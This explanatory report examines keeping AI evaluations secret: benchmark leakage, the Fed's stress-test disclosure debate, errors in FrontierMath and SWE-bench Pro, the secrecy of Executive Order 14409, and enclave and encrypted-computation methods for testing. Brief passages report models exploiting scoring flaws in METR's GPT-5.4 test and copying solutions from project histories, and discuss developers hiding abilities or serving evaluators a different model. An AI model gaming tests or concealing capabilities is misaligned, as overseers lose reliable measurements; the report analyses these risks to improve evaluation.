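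Kaggle's contests allow a more direct check, because the company ranks entrants on one part of the test data during the contest and on another part at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in 112 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had earlier examined a contest on predicting photo quality, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The leading entries did slightly worse on the data used for ranking during the contest than on the data held back until the end. Overfitting would have the opposite effect, and the difference could have been due to chance.

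One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that people who use the score only to check whether their latest entry clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule voluntarily. Few entrants try to extract the answers.

These studies predate today's language models, and the CIFAR-10 study recommended repeating the exercise on tasks such as language modelling. Still, if thousands of scored submissions did so little to weaken those tests, a regulator that tests each company's models a few times a year has little reason to worry that revealing the scores alone will weaken its own.

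### When the tasks themselves leak

That reassurance depends on entrants not having the answers. Kaggle publishes the test questions but withholds the correct labels, and ImageNet researchers by convention did not train on the test images. A score on 500 tasks can take only 501 values, so it conveys at most about nine bits. A hundred such scores convey fewer than 900 bits, about as much as a line or two of stored text. A single leaked task with its solution can contain far more, and a model can memorise it. The error formulas do not cover such leaks, because they apply only when the developer learns nothing except scores. GSM1k, the freshly written set of maths problems, revealed overfitting in several models whose developers could obtain the older test in full.

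A company can store every hidden test question that reaches its servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues therefore argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that testers must actively maintain a hidden set by rotating tasks, writing new ones or limiting how often a model is tested on them.

If each test run leaks 2% of the tasks that are still unseen, the share left after r runs is 0.98^r. About half the tasks remain unseen after 34 runs, and about 45% after 40. At a leak rate of 0.5%, it would take about 138 runs to lose half. Both rates are assumptions, since nobody has published a measured leak rate for a regulator's test suite.

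Real leaks may expose the whole test set at once, since a server that records one task will probably record them all. If each run carries a 2% chance of exposing the entire set, the chance that the set is still secret after 40 runs is also about 45%. The regulator would then have either a sound test or a worthless one, and might not know which, whereas gradual leaks would spoil about half the set and still let it learn something from the rest.

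Dividing the set helps protect the tasks in the second case, but a regulator with few tasks loses precision by doing so. Suppose the regulator splits 500 tasks into ten batches and uses one batch per run, in rotation. Over 40 runs, each batch is used four times, and its chance of staying secret is 0.98^4, or about 92%. But each model is tested on only 50 tasks, so the 95% margin for a single score grows from 6 points to 19.

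### Comparing public and hidden scores

A regulator that also has a public set of the same difficulty can check whether a model has benefited from exposure to it. Suppose that a model solves 80% of 500 public tasks and 74% of 500 hidden ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.74 × 0.26/500) ≈ 0.027

The 6-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors. If the model had no advantage on the public tasks, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 2.4% of the time. That is reasonable grounds for a closer look, but a regulator that tests 40 models should expect about one such gap by chance. With 95 tasks in each set, the same gap would be about one standard error and almost no evidence of an advantage.

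The calculation treats the tasks as independent and the two sets as equally hard. The regulator can check whether the sets are equally hard by running both on models that could not have seen the public tasks, as was done for GSM1k. A gap of zero does not prove that the hidden set has not leaked, because a developer that has obtained both sets could score equally well on each. To detect a leak from the hidden set, the regulator needs tasks that it has never sent to any developer.

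### The economics of keeping developers guessing

Secrecy also changes how developers prepare for a test. Economists and computer scientists model this as a game in which one side sets the test and the other decides how to direct its effort. Truong and colleagues apply several of these models to AI, with the regulator or benchmark maker setting the test and the developer deciding how to prepare.

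Braverman and Garg (2020) studied rules that classify people who can use resources to change their characteristics. They measured a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the resources people use on those changes, and found that the most efficient rule must contain some randomness. A fixed pass mark gives everyone just below it a reason to make a small cosmetic change. If the chance of passing rises gradually instead, a small change helps little. A hidden set that changes between runs has a similar effect, because the developer cannot know exactly which tasks its model will face. Braverman and Garg were less hopeful about secrecy itself, because they expected details of a secret rule to leak over time.

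Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) considered an employer who rewards work on several tasks but tells the worker only that it will choose at random between two sets of weights for them. This can work better for the employer than the best scheme with weights announced in advance, when workers dislike risk and know better than the employer which task they find easier. Similarly, an AI developer that knew its regulator would test only safeguards against cyber misuse could neglect safeguards against biological misuse. If the regulator might test either, and failing had serious consequences, the developer would have reason to work on both. The effect would be weaker for a rich company that could easily absorb one bad result.

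The case for secrecy is weaker when preparing for a test brings real improvement. A developer that learns what kinds of attack a regulator will try may strengthen its safeguards against all attacks of those kinds, which is what the regulator wants. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that openness can have advantages in theoretical models where people respond by improving rather than by gaming the test. The case for secrecy remains strong for tests of dangerous capabilities, where preparation may only conceal an ability.

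Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams examined this trade-off for banking regulators in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). In their analysis, a bank that knows exactly how the regulator will judge its investments can choose ones whose risk the regulator underestimates. Secrecy deters this, but it can also lead a bank to avoid a sound investment that would benefit society, for fear of failing the test. They found that a regulator that can adjust its pass mark should reveal its model if it is sufficiently uncertain about the banks' characteristics. By the same reasoning, a secret AI test could discourage a company from offering useful cyber-defence tools if the company cannot tell whether the regulator would count them as dangerous.

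### The precedent of bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has faced this choice. Every year it imagines a severe recession, called the scenario, and uses statistical models to estimate how much each large bank would lose. Since 2020 the projected losses have helped determine how much extra capital a bank must hold to absorb them. Capital requirements limit what a bank can pay its shareholders, so banks have a strong reason to do well on the test.

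For years the Fed announced its stress-test scenario in advance but only partly disclosed its statistical models, and banks still found ways to game the test. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls that in the late 2010s some banks bought short-term financial contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the scenario's. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They offered little protection, since renewing them would have become far too expensive as a recession took hold. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice.

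In December 2024 associations of banks sued the Fed over the secrecy of its stress tests. The Fed announced that it would open its models to public comment, and in October 2025 it published the equations, variables and coefficients, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argues that banks which understand their capital requirements can plan better and may lend more to households and businesses. Michelle Bowman, who heads supervision at the Fed, said public comments would also help it correct faults in the models.

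Michael Barr, a Fed governor and Bowman's predecessor, voted against the proposal. He had already compared full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate. If many did so at once, the whole system would be exposed to the same mistake. He also expected banks to complain about models they found too strict but not about those that were too lenient, so each round of comments would weaken the test. The Fed could not take the details back if disclosure turned out to be a mistake.

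Barr's figures are less conclusive. He calculated that the revised models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about $115 billion, and so lowered requirements. The Fed replied that a change to its model of bank revenue would largely cancel this out, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. The Fed made these changes alongside disclosure, so the figures do not measure the effect of disclosure itself.

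His warning about delay has more support. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the existing capital buffers in place until 2027 so it could consider public comments first. Barr objected in his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that the buffers would not reflect the banks' current risks. According to the Fed's June announcement, all 32 banks stayed above their minimum requirements in the 2026 test, but the results had no effect on how much capital any of them had to hold. This was one year's delay during a change of system, so it does not prove that the annual comment process will always slow the Fed down.

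The Fed adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, as Campbell reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). It will now invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any major model changes, and from 2028 it will average each bank's two latest results. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, gives the Fed's estimate that the reforms will halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much change to the total. Nobody yet knows whether banks will exploit the published models, because the Fed will first use the new versions in the 2027 test.

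One of the final rules could discourage narrow preparation without secrecy. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks, and the Fed will count whichever causes the greater loss, so a bank gains little by protecting itself against only one. An AI regulator could similarly test a safeguard against several kinds of attack and judge it by the worst result.

The case for publishing a bank test is weaker for AI tasks. A bank has to change its investments to improve its result, which costs money and leaves a record that supervisors can inspect. A developer with the answers to a hidden test can train a model on them cheaply, and outsiders may see no trace. However, an AI regulator can replace an exposed task more easily than the Fed can replace its model of mortgage losses.

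Barr proposed instead that the stress test no longer set capital requirements, and that ordinary regulation be used to raise them. He thought this would remove the legal argument for publishing the test's models. American AI tests currently have no binding force, so developers have little reason to challenge their secrecy in court. A regulator that enforces a statute, such as the EU AI Office, is more likely to face that challenge if it penalises a company because of a hidden test.

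## Which parts of a test should be secret, and who checks them?

A regulator can hide some parts of a test and publish the rest. Truong and colleagues would keep the test's content private and publish its design. The content consists of the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the formula that turns the results into a single score. The design is the ability that the test should measure and the evidence that the test measures it.

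In a cyber test, the regulator would hide the simulated networks and the flags. It would publish what the test measures, such as whether a model can take over a small company's network without human help, and any studies that compare test results with attacks on real networks. A developer that had the flags could train its model to repeat them, but one that knew only the design would have to make its model better at attacking networks to raise the score. Publishing the design still carries some risk, because a developer that wanted a low score would know which skills to suppress.

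### Secret questions with a public purpose

The SAT, an American university admissions exam, comes close to this arrangement. The College Board, which runs it, keeps live questions confidential and supervises candidates. It publishes detailed specifications of the exam's content and research on how well scores predict university grades for different groups of students. Outside specialists monitor how individual questions perform.

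The College Board can compare students' test scores with their grades over four years of university. Regulators have little evidence this good. A regulator that tests for dangerous capabilities is trying to prevent the outcome it predicts, so its evidence has to come from experiments, such as the laboratory trial that tested whether novices could complete the work with an AI model. Publishing a test's design helps outsiders only to the extent that such evidence exists.

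The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency, tests face recognition software in a similar way. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs that it keeps secret, often even after the test ends. It publishes its procedures and each product's error rates, meaning how often the software matches two different people or fails to match two pictures of the same person. It has also reported differences between demographic groups. Truong and colleagues call this the gold standard in face recognition, partly because NIST has no commercial stake in the results. But they rate the design as only moderately open, because outsiders see little of the specific tasks.

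Scale AI, the data company that wrote GSM1k, runs private leaderboards called SEAL. Experts write the questions, and Scale AI excludes models whose developers may have seen them in earlier testing. But the company also sells training data to developers whose models it ranks. A customer might receive data that resembles the test tasks and gain an advantage even if no test questions leak, and outsiders can't check for this because they see neither the tasks nor the data. Truong and colleagues praise SEAL's transparent methodology in their discussion, but their comparison of benchmarks rates its design as low to moderate in openness.

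They are also unclear about whether scoring should be secret. They count the scoring formula as content to hide, citing Chatbot Arena, where a fixed public formula lets companies optimise for the ranking. Elsewhere they list scoring criteria among the things a tester should publish. A score means little to readers who don't know how the tester calculated it, so a regulator could reasonably publish the general method and hide the details. For instance, it could announce that the score is the average share of attack steps completed over ten runs, but hide the weight of each task and the exact pass mark.

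The case for this arrangement rests on economic theory and on descriptions of existing tests. Nobody has run the same test under different disclosure rules and compared the results. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers want to publish everything because any hidden part can conceal bias and favour insiders. These researchers would deal with contamination by continually adding tasks. Others would hide nearly everything because they care more about an uncontaminated score than about whether outsiders can reproduce it.

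### Publishing the tasks after the exam

Secrecy can also be temporary. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an exam for language models based on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The organisers publish the rules in advance, including the input format, time limits and the tools that models may use. They keep the tasks and even the types of task secret, so developers have to prepare broadly. Each developer commits to one version of its model before the tasks are revealed. The organisers run every model on the same harness, then release the tasks, scoring code and harness so that outsiders can look for mistakes.

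Outsiders also need to know that the organisers did not change the tasks after seeing the results. Cruz and Aji suggest encrypting the task file before the exam and publishing its hash, a short string that software calculates from the file. Almost any change to the file would produce a different hash. Once the organisers release the encrypted file and the key, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody removed the tasks on which a favoured model failed. A regulator could publish the hash of a classified test today without revealing anything useful about it, and inspectors with security clearance could later check that the file was unchanged, although the hash would not show whether the tasks were any good.

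Committing to one version stops a company from entering 27 versions and publishing the best score. The company can still test many versions privately on other tasks, but it can't pick the one that happens to score best on the exam. This protection is weaker if the model stays on the company's servers. The organisers can record a version number and repeat a few questions to see whether the answers change, but they cannot detect a hidden switch to another model. Cruz and Aji would therefore report such results separately, as less certain than results from models that the organisers run themselves.

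This openness would require a regulator to have a new set of tasks for every exam, and it still could not release all of the old ones. Cruz and Aji suggest delaying or partly redacting tasks that could help attackers. That may work for a cyber task built on a specific software flaw, since the task becomes less dangerous once most users have installed the fix. Instructions for making a pathogen would stay dangerous. No one has tried the full procedure, although contests in information retrieval have long used surprise topics and central judging.

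### Faults in FrontierMath

Releasing the tasks matters because tests contain mistakes. Cruz and Aji cite a corrected version of the school maths test GSM8k. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. Faulty questions had hidden this difference, and researchers could correct them because GSM8k is public.

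FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult maths problems, is mostly private. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without saying who had paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch AI would withhold. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It received permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, but still did not explain OpenAI's access then. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known these details.

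OpenAI reported that o3 scored roughly 25% on a secret test whose problems the company could read. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consulting agency Digital Applied, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the reported score was accurate. But he told readers that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the withheld set, which was still in development, as The Decoder reported.

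A later result is somewhat reassuring. For Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI withheld 20 of the 48 private problems and their solutions from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the withheld ones. GPT-5 Pro therefore solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI could see. If access made no difference and all the problems were equally hard, five or more of the eight would come from the withheld set about 18% of the time. The result gives no sign that OpenAI's access helped, although eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage.

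The problems also had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The share rose after people checked the flags. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Digital Applied's article says earlier human reviews had suggested that only about 1 in 20 needed correction.

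Models scored higher on the corrected test, and their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). For example, Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4. The corrections alone can barely explain that rise, which is from about 17 of 48 problems solved to about 30 of the 41 private problems that remained. Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4, so the model would have had to solve all of them and gain one more elsewhere. The two scores also come from different sources and may reflect different settings or luck.

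Even a smaller rise would matter to a regulator. A wrong answer key usually marks correct answers as wrong, so it makes a model look less capable than it is. In a maths contest the developer would lose some prestige, but in a test for dangerous capabilities the error could lead the regulator to treat a model as safe when it isn't. A similar ranking wouldn't help the regulator, who needs to know whether the model crosses a threshold, not how it ranks.

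### Faults in SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI's coding test, SWE-bench Pro, has both public and secret tasks. Verdent, a company that sells coding software, counts 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks and 276 private ones. OpenAI stopped recommending the test because of an audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. There, OpenAI warns that faults like those the audit found can distort decisions about safety as well as research.

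The audit covered only the 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed, a news summary site, so OpenAI's estimate that about 30% were broken means about 220 tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the tasks came from real software projects and that many were too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models raised their scores by copying solutions from the projects' histories. Overly strict tests had the opposite effect on scores.

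The other 1,134 tasks may have the same faults. If Scale AI built them the same way and 30% are also broken, they include about 340 bad tasks that outsiders can't identify. Scores on the 1,134 tasks would still be useful for detecting contamination, but failures would be hard to interpret.

### Who would find the faults in a fully secret test?

Epoch AI itself found the errors in FrontierMath, more than a year after it announced the test. So the keeper of a private test can discover and admit its own mistakes, but this can take a long time, even for an organisation whose work is measuring AI. The keeper of a fully secret test would face less pressure to look for errors, and could correct the answer key without telling anyone that the earlier scores were wrong.

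Developers have the skills and a strong reason to look for faults in tests, but they gain more from finding some kinds than others. OpenAI, for example, audited SWE-bench Pro, which its own models take. On an ordinary benchmark, a developer gains more from exposing tasks that reject correct answers than from exposing tasks that a model can pass by cheating. The incentives reverse on a test for dangerous capabilities, where a developer may prefer a low score. Barr expected banks to complain only about models that were too strict, and his warning applies here too.

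That leaves independent reviewers who may see the tasks but may not publish them. Anyone outside the regulator would have to trust these reviewers, but at least they would not be checking their own work. They could use AI models to help, as Epoch AI did, but sending the tasks to a model on a company's servers would expose the tasks to that company. For a secret government test, the reviewers would need either a model that runs on the government's own computers or a contract that stops the company from keeping the tasks.

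### What Executive Order 14409 requires

The United States has chosen much more secrecy than Truong and colleagues recommend. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

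The order reserves "such a determination" for the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to deciding whether a particular model crosses it. Commentators have generally taken it to include the decision about individual models. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", a term the order does not define.

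Section 3 also calls for the voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' early access to a covered model. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered, and can work with the government to choose the "trusted partners", the other organisations that receive the model early. The government must protect the company's confidential information and intellectual property.

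The order classifies only the benchmarking process. It doesn't require secrecy for the voluntary framework or for how the government chooses trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. The briefing also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

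### How the secrecy spread

Within days of the order, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the order. This account comes from a *Wall Street Journal* article that relied on people familiar with the matter, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally. According to the article, officials had also told it to remove its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

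OpenAI argued for strengthening CAISI, but the White House adviser David Sacks had warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment. A White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing and that the administration was working closely together. The dispute was partly about which officials would control testing, so national security may not fully explain the halt.

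In August the White House said it had discussed its testing framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to release the details, Semafor reported. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says, based on a report by Axios, that the public would not learn which companies were invited, the criteria for evaluating models, who the trusted partners are or the reasoning behind each decision. This secrecy covers much more than the tasks and answers of a classified benchmark.

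The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The agreement meant outsiders might see at least some of the rules without waiting for Congress to act. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

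### The security reasons for secrecy

The order does not explain why the benchmark must be classified, but the main reason is clearly that publishing it could let adversaries work out which software exploits the government can and can't detect. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) accepts this risk. A cyber benchmark may also contain working attacks on real software, which are more sensitive than maths problems because adversaries could use them directly.

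A columnist for Semafor adds that early testing gives the American government a head start on new offensive and defensive tools, an advantage it would want to keep private anyway. He thinks the government has little to hide yet, because the science of AI safety is immature and most of the expertise is in private companies. He doesn't expect anyone to be able to certify a model as safe. He concedes that secret approval methods would seem strange for medicines or cars.

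His account of the framework's purpose is relevant to how much the public needs to know. If the agencies only use the 30 days to prepare their own defences, the public can benefit without seeing the test. But the framework also helps decide which organisations receive a powerful model early. A hospital network that wants access, or a small security company that competes with a trusted partner, has a direct interest in knowing the rules.

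The results may have consequences even though developers take part voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The suspension came before the new benchmark was due, so the benchmark probably played no part. But the suspension shows that the government can act against a model without a licensing system, and a secret assessment could influence a future decision like this.

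### The objections and proposed remedies

The Cato Institute argues that evaluations exist to build public trust, and that a hidden process can't do this. People may suspect that a company passed because of its political connections, or failed because it lacked them, and the government will have no public evidence to rebut them. Cato would hide the details that could help attackers and publish the rest, including the definition of a covered model and the criteria for evaluating one. It would also prefer Congress to write the framework into law, so that the rules don't change with each administration.

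As part of this criticism, Cato wants the public to know that a model has no major misalignment issues and poses no substantial risk of escaping human control. Fully disclosing the order's benchmark would not settle those questions, because the order covers advanced cyber capabilities. The complaint about unpublished criteria is still valid, because a reader who knew what the benchmark measured could at least see that it leaves these risks out.

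Hickok, who leads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects mainly to the lack of oversight. The order doesn't require unclassified summaries for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Even developers may not learn the details if their staff lack security clearance. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where agencies publish criteria and courts or independent experts can eventually examine the records. She wanted an order that established a public evaluation standard and built on CAISI's existing work.

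Those comparisons support publishing criteria more than publishing tasks. A carmaker that prepares for a published crash test usually has to build a stronger car, whereas a developer that trains on leaked answers can raise its model's score without otherwise improving the model. Congressional oversight avoids this problem because auditors with clearance could examine the classified benchmark and report publicly on whether the agencies apply it consistently.

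In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and specialists in AI and cybersecurity. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for federal use. Liu acknowledges that the extra step would take time and money.

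Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. The criteria might cover operators of power grids or makers of widely used software. A company could then see why it had or hadn't qualified, and the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

The research centres would be independent of AI developers, because their agreements restrict outside work and they don't depend on developers' money. They would be less independent of the government. Liu presents their existing contracts with the Defense Department as an advantage, but the NSA is part of that department. Their reviewers could still catch a wrong answer key or a test that rejects correct solutions. They might be less willing to challenge a classification decision or report that officials had favoured a company, so congressional oversight would still be necessary.

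### Which secrets protect something?

Secrecy can stop developers from gaming a test or keep dangerous knowledge from attackers. The American government also withholds some information whose secrecy serves neither purpose. The table gives a judgement for each kind of information, because nobody has measured the effects of disclosure in a government test.

| Information | Does secrecy prevent gaming? | Does it protect dangerous knowledge? |
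|---|---|---|
| Current tasks, answers and target systems | Yes | Often, in cyber and biology |
| Exact pass mark and task weights | To some extent | Rarely |
| Results for each attack technique | To some extent | Yes, if they expose gaps in defences |
| Overall result for a released model | Very little | Very little |
| What the test measures and how well it does so | Very little | Rarely |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | No | No |
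| Who wrote, funded or has seen the test | No | Rarely |

It is hard to decide whether the pass mark should be secret. A developer that knows the exact number can aim just below it, and the economic models of secrecy suggest that some uncertainty discourages such small adjustments. But if nobody outside the government can see the pass mark, officials can move it for a favoured company. The regulator could describe the pass mark in words, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and keep the number secret. It could fix the number before testing and publish a hash of it combined with a long random string, so that nobody could find the number by trying every possibility. Auditors could later confirm that the number had not changed.

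Overall results are easier to publish than the American policy implies. Britain's AISI has reported success rates for named models, the number of steps they completed in simulated attacks and the limits of those simulations, all without releasing the tasks. An attacker might learn from such results which model to use, but developers already advertise their models' capabilities. The case for secrecy is stronger for an unreleased model, because the result could reveal a company's plans, but this commercial reason no longer applies once the company releases the model.

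The names of trusted partners also need to be handled separately from the criteria for choosing them. Publishing the names would let outsiders check for favouritism, but it could also show thieves which organisations to attack to steal access to a restricted model. A regulator could immediately publish the criteria and the number of partners in each industry, and give the names to congressional auditors.

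Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath shows one way to disclose mistakes in a secret test. Epoch AI published the number of problems it had corrected and removed in each tier, while keeping all but 12 of the 338 remaining problems private. The NSA could report the same figures for its classified benchmark, and say whether any decision about a model had changed, without revealing any tasks.

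## How can a secret test be run on a company's secret model?

An evaluator has to give its tasks to the model it is testing. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can copy the tasks. The evaluator could keep the tasks on its own machines, but then the developer would have to send the model's weights there, and few companies will do that.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this the mutual privacy problem in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. For the evaluation to work, each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

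The evaluator wants to hide its tasks and scoring methods. It needs to know exactly which version of the model it is testing, and often needs a version without safeguards. The developer wants to hide the model's weights, architecture and training data. It doesn't strictly need to read the tasks, but it wants assurance that the evaluator keeps to agreed limits. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the tasks.

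### The developer's servers and a promise not to keep logs

Outside evaluators commonly reach a model through an API, a connection through which their software sends text to the developer's servers and receives the model's replies. This is cheap because the developer already has the hardware. It also suits long tasks that use tools, because evaluators can run the test harness and any simulated network on their own machines.

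A cyber range exposes less of its content to the developer's servers than a written question does, because the servers receive only the parts of the range that the model explores, while a prompt usually contains the whole question. But a successful run sends the servers a complete worked solution, so the tasks that a model can solve are the most exposed.

The developer could break its promise and keep logs, and logged tasks can end up in training data by accident. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) note in *TRUCE* that even a well-meaning company can find it hard to separate test questions from everything else users send. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators receive this, or whether an outsider could verify it. As a precaution, the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3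 only on a "semi-private" set and did not send their fully private puzzles to a commercial server.

A developer could also give the evaluator a different model from the one it sells. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and then changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

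Hiding the test from the developer also limits how much the developer can help. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help by giving evaluators deeper access and more information about the model.

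### Handing over a copy of the model

If the evaluator runs the model on its own machines, the developer cannot see the test. The evaluator can run tasks of any length, attach any tools and examine the model's internals. This is routine for models whose weights are public. For a secret model, the developer has to trust the evaluator not to leak the weights and to report the results honestly. The evaluator also has to pay for the computers and protect them from thieves, including foreign intelligence services.

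In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. Some evaluators get direct access to weights for other purposes, such as studying a model's internal activity, but usually only if they have a close relationship with the developer.

A trusted third party could instead receive both the model and the tasks, run the test, and give each side only the agreed results. Long tasks that use tools would work as they do on an evaluator's own machines, and the computing would cost about the same. The third party could betray either side, and if it served several companies, it would hold their valuable model weights in one place. Bucknall and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be political, because developers would have to give up some control over the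 process.

### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts the data in its memory, so even the company that owns the machine cannot read it. The enclave can act as the third party, and nobody has to trust the people who run it.

The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. Anyone can check from the manufacturer's certificates that a signature came from a genuine chip. Before the test, the enclave calculates a hash of the software it is running and signs the hash. Anyone can rebuild most of that software from public source code and check that the hash matches. Each side therefore knows, before sending any data, how the enclave will treat it.

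The two sides may also want to hide some of their code, such as the developer's software for running the model or the evaluator's scoring method. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Nothing runs until both sides approve it.

The researchers tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with private prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons and from Singapore's AI safety institute. They believe this was the first time the technology had protected both one organisation's proprietary weights and another's closed benchmark. A 2024 pilot with AISI and Anthropic used five rows of a biology dataset and GPT-2, an old model with public weights.

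The evaluator no longer has to trust the developer alone, but it must trust that the cloud company and the chipmaker will not work together against it. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators relied on the chipmakers not to collude with Google. A regulator could avoid this by renting the enclave from a different cloud company. A flaw in the enclave's software or a leak of the chip's secret could also expose both the test and the model. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or for OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software, so an independent attempt to break the system would be useful.

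The computing overhead is low. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, citing earlier work. Rajore and colleagues measured about 1% for Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023, and about 18% for BERT, a much smaller one.

It is less certain that enclaves can handle long tasks with tools. The Gemini pilot used prompts and answers. A cyber range would have to run inside the enclave or communicate with it, command by command, through a channel both sides accepted. A frontier model would also need many chips working together. The pilot's enclave released only aggregate results, but reviewers of METR's test of GPT-5.4 had to read records of what the model did to discover that it had exploited flaws in the scoring. An evaluator would need the developer's agreement to take such records out of the enclave.

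### Encrypted computation

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chipmaker. In secure multi-party computation, two computers work out a result together without either one seeing the other's data. A simple version splits each secret number into two random-looking parts that add up to it, such as 5,312 and −5,305 for 7, and puts one part on each computer. To add two secret numbers, each computer adds the parts it holds. Multiplication is harder because the computers have to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token.

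Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India tested one such system, EzPC, with Llama 2 7B. Each test item took about 12.3 seconds, compared with 0.053 seconds on a trusted third party's machine, so the full test of 5,153 items would take about 17.6 hours instead of under 5 minutes. The two computers would also have to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data, whereas a third party would need to receive only about 26 gigabytes.

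The researchers call this overhead tractable, which is reasonable for a short test on a small model. Their timing samples were 100 tokens long. At the same rate, a single run of 100 million tokens, which AISI has allowed on its cyber ranges, would take about 140 days. A frontier model would take longer because it is much larger than Llama 2 7B, and generating text one token at a time would slow it further. Encrypted computation therefore cannot yet handle long tasks with tools.

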